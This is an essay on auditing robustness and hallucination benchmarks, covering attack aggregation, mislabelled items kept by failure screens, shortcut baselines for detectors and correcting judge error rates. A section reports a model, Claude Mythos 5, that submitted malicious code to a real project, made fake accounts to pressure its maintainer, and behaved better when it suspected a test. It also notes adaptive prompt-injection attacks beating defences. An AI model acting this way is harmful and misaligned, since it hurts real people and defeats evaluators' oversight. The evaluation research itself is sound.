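Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly. One attack makes it fail on 30 of them and another on 25, with 10 pictures failing under both. Accuracy is 70% under the first attack and 75% under the second, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture succeeds on 45, so accuracy should be reported as 55%. Averaging the two scores would give 72.5%. Adding a third attack would either lower the 55% or leave it unchanged.

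AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, applies this rule to image classifiers. It combines four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune, and counts a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein used it to test more than 50 published models that were supposed to resist attack. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The original testers had mostly used attacks that were too weak or badly suited to the defence.

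The same problem has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules or follow a third party's instructions. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

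AutoAttack's score is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because its four attacks are fixed and a developer can build a defence that stops only those four. An auditor should therefore ask whether the attacker knew about the defence and how many attempts each item got. A graph of successful attacks against attempts is useful too. If successes are still rising when the testers stop, the published accuracy depends on how many attempts they made.

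Invalid changes, by contrast, make a model look less robust than it is. If an altered sentence means something else, the test counts the model's correct answer as a successful attack. In image tests, a strict limit on how far each pixel may change usually keeps the label valid. Text has no equivalent limit, since one small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attacks on text therefore need both a strong search and a human check.

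### Keeping what models get wrong

When models do too well on a benchmark, its makers often build a harder one from the items that models still fail. This method, a failure screen, collects difficult items but also mislabelled ones, because a model that answers a mislabelled item correctly is marked wrong.

Haolin Guo of Meta measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo then looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear new label, 61% had been mislabelled.

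The arithmetic is simple. Let π be the share of wrong labels among all N images, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen, and f the share of all images that survive. The screen lets through πcN wrongly labelled images and fN images altogether, so the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = πc/f.

Here f is 1,892/50,000, or 3.8%. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 3.8%/0.111, so about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survive. The same calculation for correctly labelled images, 0.39 × 3.8%/0.889, gives 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image is about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

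The table applies the formula to other screens that Guo ran on the same images. Two copy the rules behind published benchmarks. ImageNet-D kept images that four models misclassified, and ImageNet-Hard kept images that a model called CLIP couldn't classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Screen | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
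|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One classifier fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% | 19% |
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 53.6% | 16% | 1.7% |

Each time a screen halves the number of survivors, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of about 1.4. The factor would be 1 if the screen removed images regardless of their labels, and 2 if it never removed a wrongly labelled image. Guo fitted this relationship on one group of classifiers, and it predicted the results for two other groups with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less accurate on new collections of images. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection made by the same procedure, it predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers failed, but the true figure was 67%.

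Another 26% of the survivors have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the other objects. Only 11% are what a benchmark maker would want, which is correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could identify.

These figures depend on which relabelling is used, and the two relabellings differ on 14% of the images. Under the older one, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, compared with 69% of the survivors' labels. The pattern is the same, so the choice of relabelling doesn't explain it.

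### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

We can't use the copied rule to estimate how many errors are in the released ImageNet-Hard, because the benchmark's makers also cleaned it by hand. They removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the benchmark's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could match 5,464 of them to images with a clear new label. For 32% of these, ImageNet-Hard accepts only wrong answers.

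This matters a lot for a claim about a score, but less for a ranking. On the ImageNet half, 51% of the best model's errors fall on images where none of the accepted answers is correct. When Guo accepted only objects that annotators had found in the picture, that model's accuracy rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it also lost credit for naming objects that weren't there. The top ten models moved by at most two places. The errors in the accepted answers evidently didn't favour some models over others as much as POPE's wrong "yes" labels did.

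ImageNet-A is a counterexample. Its makers kept web photographs that a classifier got wrong, but when one annotator labelled a sample of 200 without seeing any model's answers, only 10% of the original labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The estimate is rough because the annotator marked 60 of the images as unclear, and the share ranges from 7% if all of those count as correctly labelled to 37% if none do.

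Part of the explanation is that ImageNet-A allows only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 possible answers. Guo applied a similar rule to the ImageNet images of those 200 classes, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. With all 1,000 answers allowed, 6.9% of the images survived, and 28% of these had wrong labels. With only 200 allowed, 2.3% survived, and 24% of these had wrong labels. By the formula, the restriction cut the survival rate of wrongly labelled images from about 30% to 9%, roughly in proportion to the overall drop. A classifier that can't answer "wolf" can't mistake a husky for one, so fewer images survive, whether or not their labels are right. The screen therefore looks very strict but isn't much better at selecting wrongly labelled images.

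But 24% is still far above 10%. After the screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many of the remaining errors. The photographs also came from a different source, which may explain some of the gap.

Guo used two vision-language models as judges, and they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had identified in ImageNet-A. They had caught about two thirds of the wrong labels among screened ImageNet images. An auditor who uses models to check a screened benchmark should first test them on a human-labelled sample from that benchmark.

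A screen can still be a useful first step if people then check the images it selects. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of one object. Thirty-six other models averaged 22% accuracy on the screened images and 44% on the confirmed ones, compared with 79% on all of ImageNet's validation images. The confirmed images are still hard, and wrong labels no longer cause the difficulty.

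### Text benchmarks built from failures

The formula applies to any test with an answer key, but its numbers have to come from that test. Nobody seems to have measured them for text benchmarks as thoroughly as Guo did for images. The closest evidence in that study comes from VQA v2's questions about pictures. The official answer is disputed, meaning that most annotators didn't give it, for 19% of all the questions and 66% of those that all six tested models failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. In AdVQA, whose questions had also fooled a model, only 10.5% of the answers are disputed, possibly because its makers threw out questions that annotators judged invalid.

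*From Small to Large* (2026) gives three examples of the problem in text, taken from 107 medical questions that twelve models all failed. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, one has cut-off answer options, and the third has an official answer garbled by a typographical error. These are illustrations and no clinician reviewed them, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 107 are faulty. The MMLU comparison in the previous section is stronger evidence, since nearly all the disputed answer keys proved wrong. But that comparison used questions on which all the models gave the same answer, while a failure screen also keeps questions on which they fail in different ways.

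The effect therefore likely carries over to text, although its size is unknown. It will probably be largest where models rarely miss a question with a correct answer key, because wrong keys then account for most of the failures. On a very hard test, models also miss many questions with correct keys, so wrong keys account for a smaller share of the failures.

This matters for hallucination benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience, whose makers also used models to check that the questions were hard enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the candidate questions had a wrong answer key, and that such a filter kept 20% of all questions but 80% of those with a wrong key. The finished test would have 0.02 × 0.8/0.2, or 8%, wrong keys, and correct answers to those questions could be counted as hallucinations. Benchmark makers can show whether filtering raised the error rate by publishing how many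 candidate questions they started with, how many they kept, and the rate of wrong keys in random samples from before and after filtering.

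## Looking for ways to pass without the ability

A benchmark can have a correct answer key and sound inputs and still give high scores to systems that lack the ability it claims to measure. To check for this, an auditor builds a baseline that can't have the ability and runs it on the same items. If the baseline scores well, the test can be passed some other way, so a high score is weak evidence of the ability.

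To build a baseline that lacks the ability, the auditor removes the information the ability needs and leaves everything else. In a test of vision, the auditor hides the image. In a test of whether summaries are faithful to a source document, the auditor hides the document. If a detector is supposed to read a model's internal states, its baseline gets only the text. When the detectors train on part of the dataset, the baseline should train on the same part. Otherwise, the shortcut will look weaker than it is.

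For POPE, the simplest baseline is the fixed "yes" described earlier. A better one would answer "yes" for common objects and "no" for rare ones without looking at the picture. It should beat 50% on the version with random absent objects, because people and chairs appear in many photographs and most randomly chosen objects are rarer. It should do much worse on the "popular" version, where the absent objects are common ones. On the random version, a model's lead over this baseline is better evidence that the model uses the picture than its lead over 50%.

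A high baseline score doesn't prove that the models use the shortcut, since two methods can both score 90% for different reasons. The auditor can check how the models do on items the baseline gets wrong, although a disproportionate number of these will be mislabelled. A low baseline score rules out only the shortcut the auditor tried. A vision-language model that does well without the image may have memorised the items, which the contamination check covers.

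### A text-only control for detectors

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied this idea to hallucination detectors. It compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models. It ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the other models with a handful of methods on two datasets.

Most of the methods look for signs of hallucination in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Some are supervised probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAPLMA, from 2023, reads the state of a single layer at the last word of the response. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT averages the states over the whole response at four layers and uses the differences between layers. Other methods, such as SelfCheckGPT, need no labels. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question several times and looks for contradictions.

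The control, TXTEMB, measures how many words two answers share, with more weight on rare words. The results below are AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Answer text in the prompt | TXTEMB | DRIFT | SAPLMA | Best of the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
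| MedHallu | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Legal | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| RAGTruth | no | n/a | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, the first four datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by comparing their wording. They treat a detector's score as an artefact of the dataset if it is within 0.05 of TXTEMB's, and conclude that such artefacts explain much of the field's reported progress.

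The table supports a narrower conclusion, because only six of the 22 methods score above 0.7 on HaluEval, and the paper lists five of those as its own. The other 16 evidently didn't benefit from the shortcut, if it exists. Some of their low scores may also come from the set-up. SelfCheckGPT gets 0.43 here, slightly worse than guessing, but *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% accuracy for it on HaluEval's question-answering part, with different models generating the answers.

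### Checking the control itself

The printed formula for TXTEMB is

s(r) = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer, r_ref is the reference answer and tfidf turns each into a list of weighted word counts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which response r the detector is scoring, so both responses in a pair get the same value. In a dataset made of such pairs, the hallucinated and the correct responses then have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The formula can't have produced 0.98.

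Perhaps the program compared each response with the reference. If the correct response is the reference, its similarity is 1, and any hallucinated response with different words scores lower. That would give an AUROC close to 1 on every paired dataset, which roughly fits HaluEval but not MedHallu (0.71) or TruthfulQA (0.69). The appendix doesn't explain the calculation further, so it remains unclear what TXTEMB measured.

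A baseline that sees the reference is also unfair unless the detectors see it too, because anyone with the answer key can do well even on a sound test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the detectors do see it, because both answers are in the prompt. But *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing model safety, says that each HaluEval prompt contains either factual or hallucinated content. If so, a detector running on HaluEval in its usual form never sees the reference. A fairer control would learn from the wording of single responses, without the question, source or reference. The auditor would put both responses from each pair in the training set or both in the test set.

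Other evidence also suggests that HaluEval is too easy for some detectors. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced its prepared answers with ones that the model wrote freely, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. However, this changed both the hallucinations and the prompt format, so either could have caused the drop. DRIFT's score on HaluEval also varies between the paper's tables, from 0.96 in the main results to 0.91 in the table of statistical checks and 0.64 in a table on transfer between datasets.

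### Chance on one dataset, 0.91 on another

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in their table a method called PRISM scored 0.39, and a probe that measures how much hidden states vary across ten responses scored 0.78. On a test set of 100 responses, about 31 of them hallucinated, a detector that guesses would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. The 0.78 is therefore either a misprint or a real success that contradicts the paper's conclusion.

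RAGTruth's hallucinations are detectable. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge responses from the benchmark's question-answering part, and it caught 86% of those with hallucinations. Their precision and accuracy figures imply that it also correctly accepted about 79% of those without.

The scores may be at chance level because the labels didn't match the responses. In that part of RAGTruth, people annotated responses from six older models, none of which is among *PARALLAX*'s 12. If the probes were applied to new responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the old labels don't apply, and we would expect scores near 0.5. If they were applied to the old responses, the hidden states come from a model processing another model's text, which is a different task from detecting a model's own hallucinations.

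The results are most favourable on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both score about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.88 across the 12 models. But the results table lists TXTEMB at 0.77 on the same benchmark, while a figure in the paper shows about 0.50. If 0.77 is right, wording alone might account for a good part of the probes' success.

The interval around DRIFT's 0.915 is also suspiciously narrow, at 0.889 to 0.938. The paper describes a held-out fifth of each dataset, which is 100 items for HaluBench, and a standard approximation for that many items gives roughly 0.86 to 0.97. The published width is consistent with scoring all 500 items. Scoring all 500 is fine if each prediction came from a probe that hadn't trained on that item, but otherwise it would inflate the score.

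Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute HaluBench's labels to an automated judge from the company PatronusAI. An auditor should confirm this in HaluBench's own documentation, because it affects how to interpret the 0.91. If a language model made the labels, a probe may have learned to predict that model's labels, including its mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect on their own dataset. When they replaced human labels with a language model's, the F1 score of a detector that was itself a prompted language model rose from 0.692 to 0.929. A fine-tuned detector's score rose much less, from 0.663 to 0.708.

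### Response length as a baseline

Answer length is a simpler control that doesn't need a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on answers that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave to three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini labeled the wrong answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the three sets.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings across ten answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
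| Eigenscore (variety of hidden states across ten answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral-7B, Eigenscore does no better than counting the words in a single answer, and its correlation with length is 0.894. Semantic entropy beats length on both models, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 when length is averaged over ten answers. Comparing it with the chance score of 0.5 instead would make it look much better.

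Length may be a real sign of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent and that early errors lead to further ones. A detector based on length could then be useful in practice, though not when answers are limited to one word. But length doesn't establish whether an answer is true, so anyone who claims that a detector measures a model's uncertainty needs to show that it improves on length alone.

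An auditor can check whether a detector relies on length by comparing only responses of similar length. Suppose 80% of hallucinated responses are long and 80% of correct ones are short. A detector that flags every long response ranks the hallucinated one higher in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of random pairs and ties in another 32%. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.80. Within either length group, every pair ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that uses something other than length should stay above 0.5 in both groups.

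Answer length can also bias the labels. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with the reference. Mistral-7B's answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) always failed this test, whether or not they were true. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers four times, without changing the content, the measured AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

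### Inserted and natural hallucinations

A detector may also find hallucinations easily because someone inserted them deliberately. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the dataset's false samples on instruction, and a filter then kept the difficult ones. This takes little work and seems to label the samples automatically, but Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to insert an error when told to, and that the supposedly clean answers may also contain errors. Inserted errors may also differ in style from those models make unprompted.

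Chen and colleagues set out seven requirements for a benchmark that tests hallucination detectors:

1. The hallucinations arose naturally, in a model's ordinary responses.
2. People verified the labels of the test items.
3. The tasks use long source documents, in which errors are hard to spot.
4. The benchmark supplies training labels with realistic mistakes in them, as developers' own training data usually has.
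5. The hallucinations include both contradictions of the source and claims that the source can't confirm.
6. Several language models wrote the responses.
7. The items cover several subject areas.

They regard the first two as essential. The fourth is more useful to developers than to validity, since a test can measure detection without supplying training data. None of the 23 existing benchmarks they reviewed meets all seven requirements. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, does, as expected given that they also wrote the requirements.

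A detector fine-tuned separately on HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ had F1 scores of 0.996, 0.671 and 0.663. These scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. Hallucinations make up half of HaluEval's test items, while the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that they make up only about 18% of RAGTruth's and 35% of TRIVIA+'s. The next table removes this effect by averaging the share of hallucinated responses that the detector catches and the share of clean ones that it passes. Guessing would give an average of 50%.

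| Detector | HaluEval (inserted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, no training | 82% | 83% | 77% |

HaluEval is easy for a detector trained on it but not for the judge, which does about equally well on HaluEval's inserted errors and RAGTruth's natural ones. This suggests that the inserted errors share some feature that a detector can learn in training. HaluEval also has about 20,000 question-answering samples, compared with RAGTruth's 989, so the extra training data could explain part of the gap. Training on equal numbers of samples from each dataset, then testing the HaluEval detector on natural errors, would help to separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues leave tests across datasets for later work.

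Natural hallucinations can be hard to label. After two rounds of training, TRIVIA+'s individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each item needed several votes. Natural items can also be unrepresentative. To find more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference.

FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark by Forrest Sheng Bao and colleagues, is a stronger case. It consists of human-labelled summaries by modern language models, so it meets both essential requirements, but it uses summaries on which well-known detectors disagreed. Even the best detectors had accuracies near 50%. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those items is 50%, however accurate they are on others. FaithBench is useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but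 its scores don't estimate how often a detector errs on ordinary summaries.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass a safety test by recognising that it is being tested. The best recent evidence comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

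In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises for AISI. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Two later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's later models is real, because those models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs.

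A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, recognises a share q of the tests, and attacks in a share f of the rest. The measured attack rate is

(1 − q) × f.

With f at 60%, raising q from zero to 95% cuts the measured attack rate from 60% to 3%, although the model behaves the same whenever it doesn't suspect a test. Auditors can report the attack rate separately for runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but models may recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

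Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated, but they were real.

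Tests that only ask questions have a different weakness. The researchers resumed the original task in a simulation and edited the model's notes to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more signs, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16. A questionnaire about harmful actions would have given this model a good score.

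A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably affects some robustness benchmarks more than others. A model has little reason to treat a typing error differently in a test, and AISI's evidence covers only cybersecurity exercises. Scores for resistance to deliberate attack are more likely to be distorted, because a model that suspects a test may refuse requests it would otherwise follow. The measured resistance could then be too high even if the testers had tried every possible attack. An auditor can run the same attacks in an obvious test setting and in a setting that closely resembles ordinary use, then report both scores and how often the model voiced suspicion in each.

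## Checking the scorer

A benchmark's result can be wrong even if every item and every answer in the key is sound, because the scorer may misgrade responses. The auditor needs to know which mistakes the scorer makes, how often it makes them, and whether the error rates differ between models.

### Matching words and objects

Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to an answer in the key. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) includes the question "Where is the spoon in the picture?", with "Nowhere" as the answer in the key. Under exact match, a model that answers "There is no spoon in the picture" gets zero.

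Many detector studies use a softer rule, word overlap with the key, and several set the threshold for a correct answer at 0.3 or 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared such labels with human ones on 900 answers from three small models, which all answered the same 300 questions. The thresholds that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, because a full sentence shares few of its words with a two-word key. The usual thresholds would probably mark many correct answers as wrong. Even the best thresholds gave a Cohen's kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48.

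CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) looks for objects instead of whole answers. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed it for COCO photographs. A program goes through the caption word by word and uses a list of synonyms to match words to 80 kinds of object, so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks each object against a list of what is in the picture. There are two scores:

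CHAIRi = mentioned objects that are not in the picture / all mentioned objects

CHAIRs = captions with at least one such object / all captions

One model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its CHAIRi is 1/3 and its CHAIRs is 1. Another model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored 0 on both.

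The list of objects in each picture combines COCO's marked objects with those named in human-written captions. Each source misses some objects. COCO marks dining tables, for example, but people also write "table" for a coffee table. People also leave many objects out of their captions. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, the measured hallucination rate rose, mostly because it included objects that were really there.

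CHAIR checks the objects named in a caption without taking context into account. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, where CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. CHAIR doesn't count an error when a caption describes two people and the picture shows one. It also doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out, as *THRONE* (2024) points out. OpenCHAIR, described in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), uses a language model to check whether each object is in the reference caption. This removes CHAIR's limit of 80 objects but adds the language model's own errors.

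### Splitting a text into claims

A biography can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that splits such a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a source:

FActScore of a response = supported facts / all facts in the response.

The model's score is the average share of supported facts in its responses, and prompts it declines don't count. A biography with 20 facts, 16 of them supported, scores 0.8, while one with only five facts, all supported, scores 1. The paper acknowledges that a model can therefore raise its score by abstaining or writing less, so an auditor should ask for the number of facts per response and the share of prompts answered.

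*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The assumption of equal importance is the most doubtful for measuring hallucination. If a response states nine facts about a drug's history correctly but gets its dose wrong, it scores 0.9.

VeriScore, a successor, checks claims against web search results. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had marked as supported. On the claims where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Suppose VeriScore marks 80% of a model's claims as supported, and every unconfirmed verdict should be reversed. Then the true share of supported claims is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2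 × 35%, or about 85%, so the true error rate is about 15% rather than the measured 20%.

VeriScore agreed poorly with people on scientific claims. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports 69% agreement, with a kappa of 0.27. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the people mainly used the search results that VeriScore had found.

Splitting the response into claims also can't reveal what is missing from it. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared judge designs on two sets of questions that require complete answers. A judge that read the whole answer was more accurate than one that split it into claims. On one of the sets, accuracy rose by another 12.5 to 21.3 points when the judge split the reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part. But on 60 answers that Zhang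 labelled by hand, with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer did slightly better than reading it whole. The auditor therefore has to know whether an omission counts as an error before deciding which design is appropriate.

### What the judge's prompt asks for

A judge can grade a response on a scale or put it into a class such as "hallucinated". Either way, its prompt defines the error, and that definition may differ from the one in the published claim. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges with two definitions. One prompt defined a hallucination as anything that the reference answer didn't support. The other told the judges to look for contradictions of the reference and for false claims.

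With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator considered correct, and with the second it flagged 40. Most references in these datasets are a few words long, so a correct answer that adds a true detail goes beyond them. When the researchers removed such details, the false-alarm rate under the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 of the same correct answers with the first prompt and 24 with the second. Both judges are strong models, so an auditor can't tell from a judge's general ability how it will interpret a loosely worded prompt.

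### Measuring the scorer's errors

To evaluate a scorer, the auditor needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated responses that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of clean responses that it passes. The procedure is the same for a judge, a claim checker or a word-matching program:

1. Draw responses at random from every model in the comparison, preferably to the same questions.
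2. Have people label them by the definition in the published claim, without seeing the model's name or the scorer's verdict.
3. Run the scorer on them with the same prompt, settings and model version as in the benchmark.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, with intervals.

The table does this for two of Valjakka and colleagues' judges, using the second prompt. The sensitivities and specificities follow from the published error counts.

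| Model that wrote the answers | Hallucinated, by human label | GPT-5.4: sensitivity / specificity | GPT-5.4: share flagged | Llama-3-8B: sensitivity / specificity | Llama-3-8B: share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 0.85 / 0.91 | 37.7% | 0.49 / 0.94 | 22.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 0.90 / 0.88 | 47.0% | 0.37 / 0.92 | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 0.89 / 0.73 | 58.7% | 0.24 / 0.99 | 12.7% |

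As a judge, GPT-5.4 ranks the three models correctly, but its scores put the gap between the best and the worst at 21 points instead of 13 because it wrongly flags many more of Mistral-7B's correct answers than of the other models'. Llama-3-8B, another of the seven judges, misses most hallucinations. All seven had passed a preliminary check on simple invented cases, so judges also need to be tested on real responses.

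A judge's accuracy on another dataset isn't a substitute either. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini agreed with TruthfulQA's human labels on 95.3% of answers and missed 0.46% of the wrong ones. On Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers, the same judge agreed with the human labels on about 86% and missed 16% of the hallucinations, even with the better prompt.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence, since they can share mistakes. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the same label to 97.7% of the answers to a set of trivia questions. But Gemini's safety filters caused it to decline to label nearly 30% of the items, and a score that leaves out such items doesn't measure performance on the full test.

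If the judge makes several decisions per response, the auditor should check the final label. If each of five decisions is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates the final labels for this reason.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in code, is a good recent example of the procedure. The researchers labelled 138 responses before looking at the judge's verdicts, and found that the judge caught 93% of the hallucinations and that 89% of its flags were right. However, they settled every disagreement by looking again with the judge's verdict in view, and didn't recheck the agreements, so these figures may be a little too high. They also pooled the responses from all the models, so the figures don't show whether the judge is more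 accurate on some models than on others.

### Correcting the observed rate

Once the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a short calculation gives an estimate of the true rate. Let r be the true share of hallucinated responses. The judge flags some of these correctly and some of the clean responses wrongly, so

observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with r gives

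observed rate = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

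Suppose a judge flags 10% of a model's responses, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated hallucination rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. At that rate, 59 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 clean responses, so almost half of its 100 flags are false.

If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the estimate is 0/0.80, or 0%, because such a judge would flag 10% of the responses of a model that never hallucinates. A five-point difference in specificity thus changes the estimate from about one hallucination in 17 responses to none. The rarer hallucinations are, the more the estimate depends on specificity. A negative estimate means that the judge flagged fewer responses than expected from false alarms alone, either by chance or because its specificity was measured on responses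 unlike these.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

In the table, Mistral-7B has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models according to Llama-3-8B's labels (12.7%) but the highest according to the human labels (51.0%). As the judge, Llama-3-8B detected only 24% of Mistral-7B's hallucinations but 49% of Gemma-2-9B's, and this difference outweighed the real difference in how often the two models hallucinate.

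Correcting all three models with the same average error rates doesn't help, because the formula subtracts the same amount from each observed rate and divides by the same number. This keeps the models in the same order and widens the gaps between them. With the judge's average sensitivity of 0.35 and specificity of 0.95, the estimates are 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 52% for Llama-3-8B and 25% for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's false lead over Gemma-2-9B grows from 10 points to 32.

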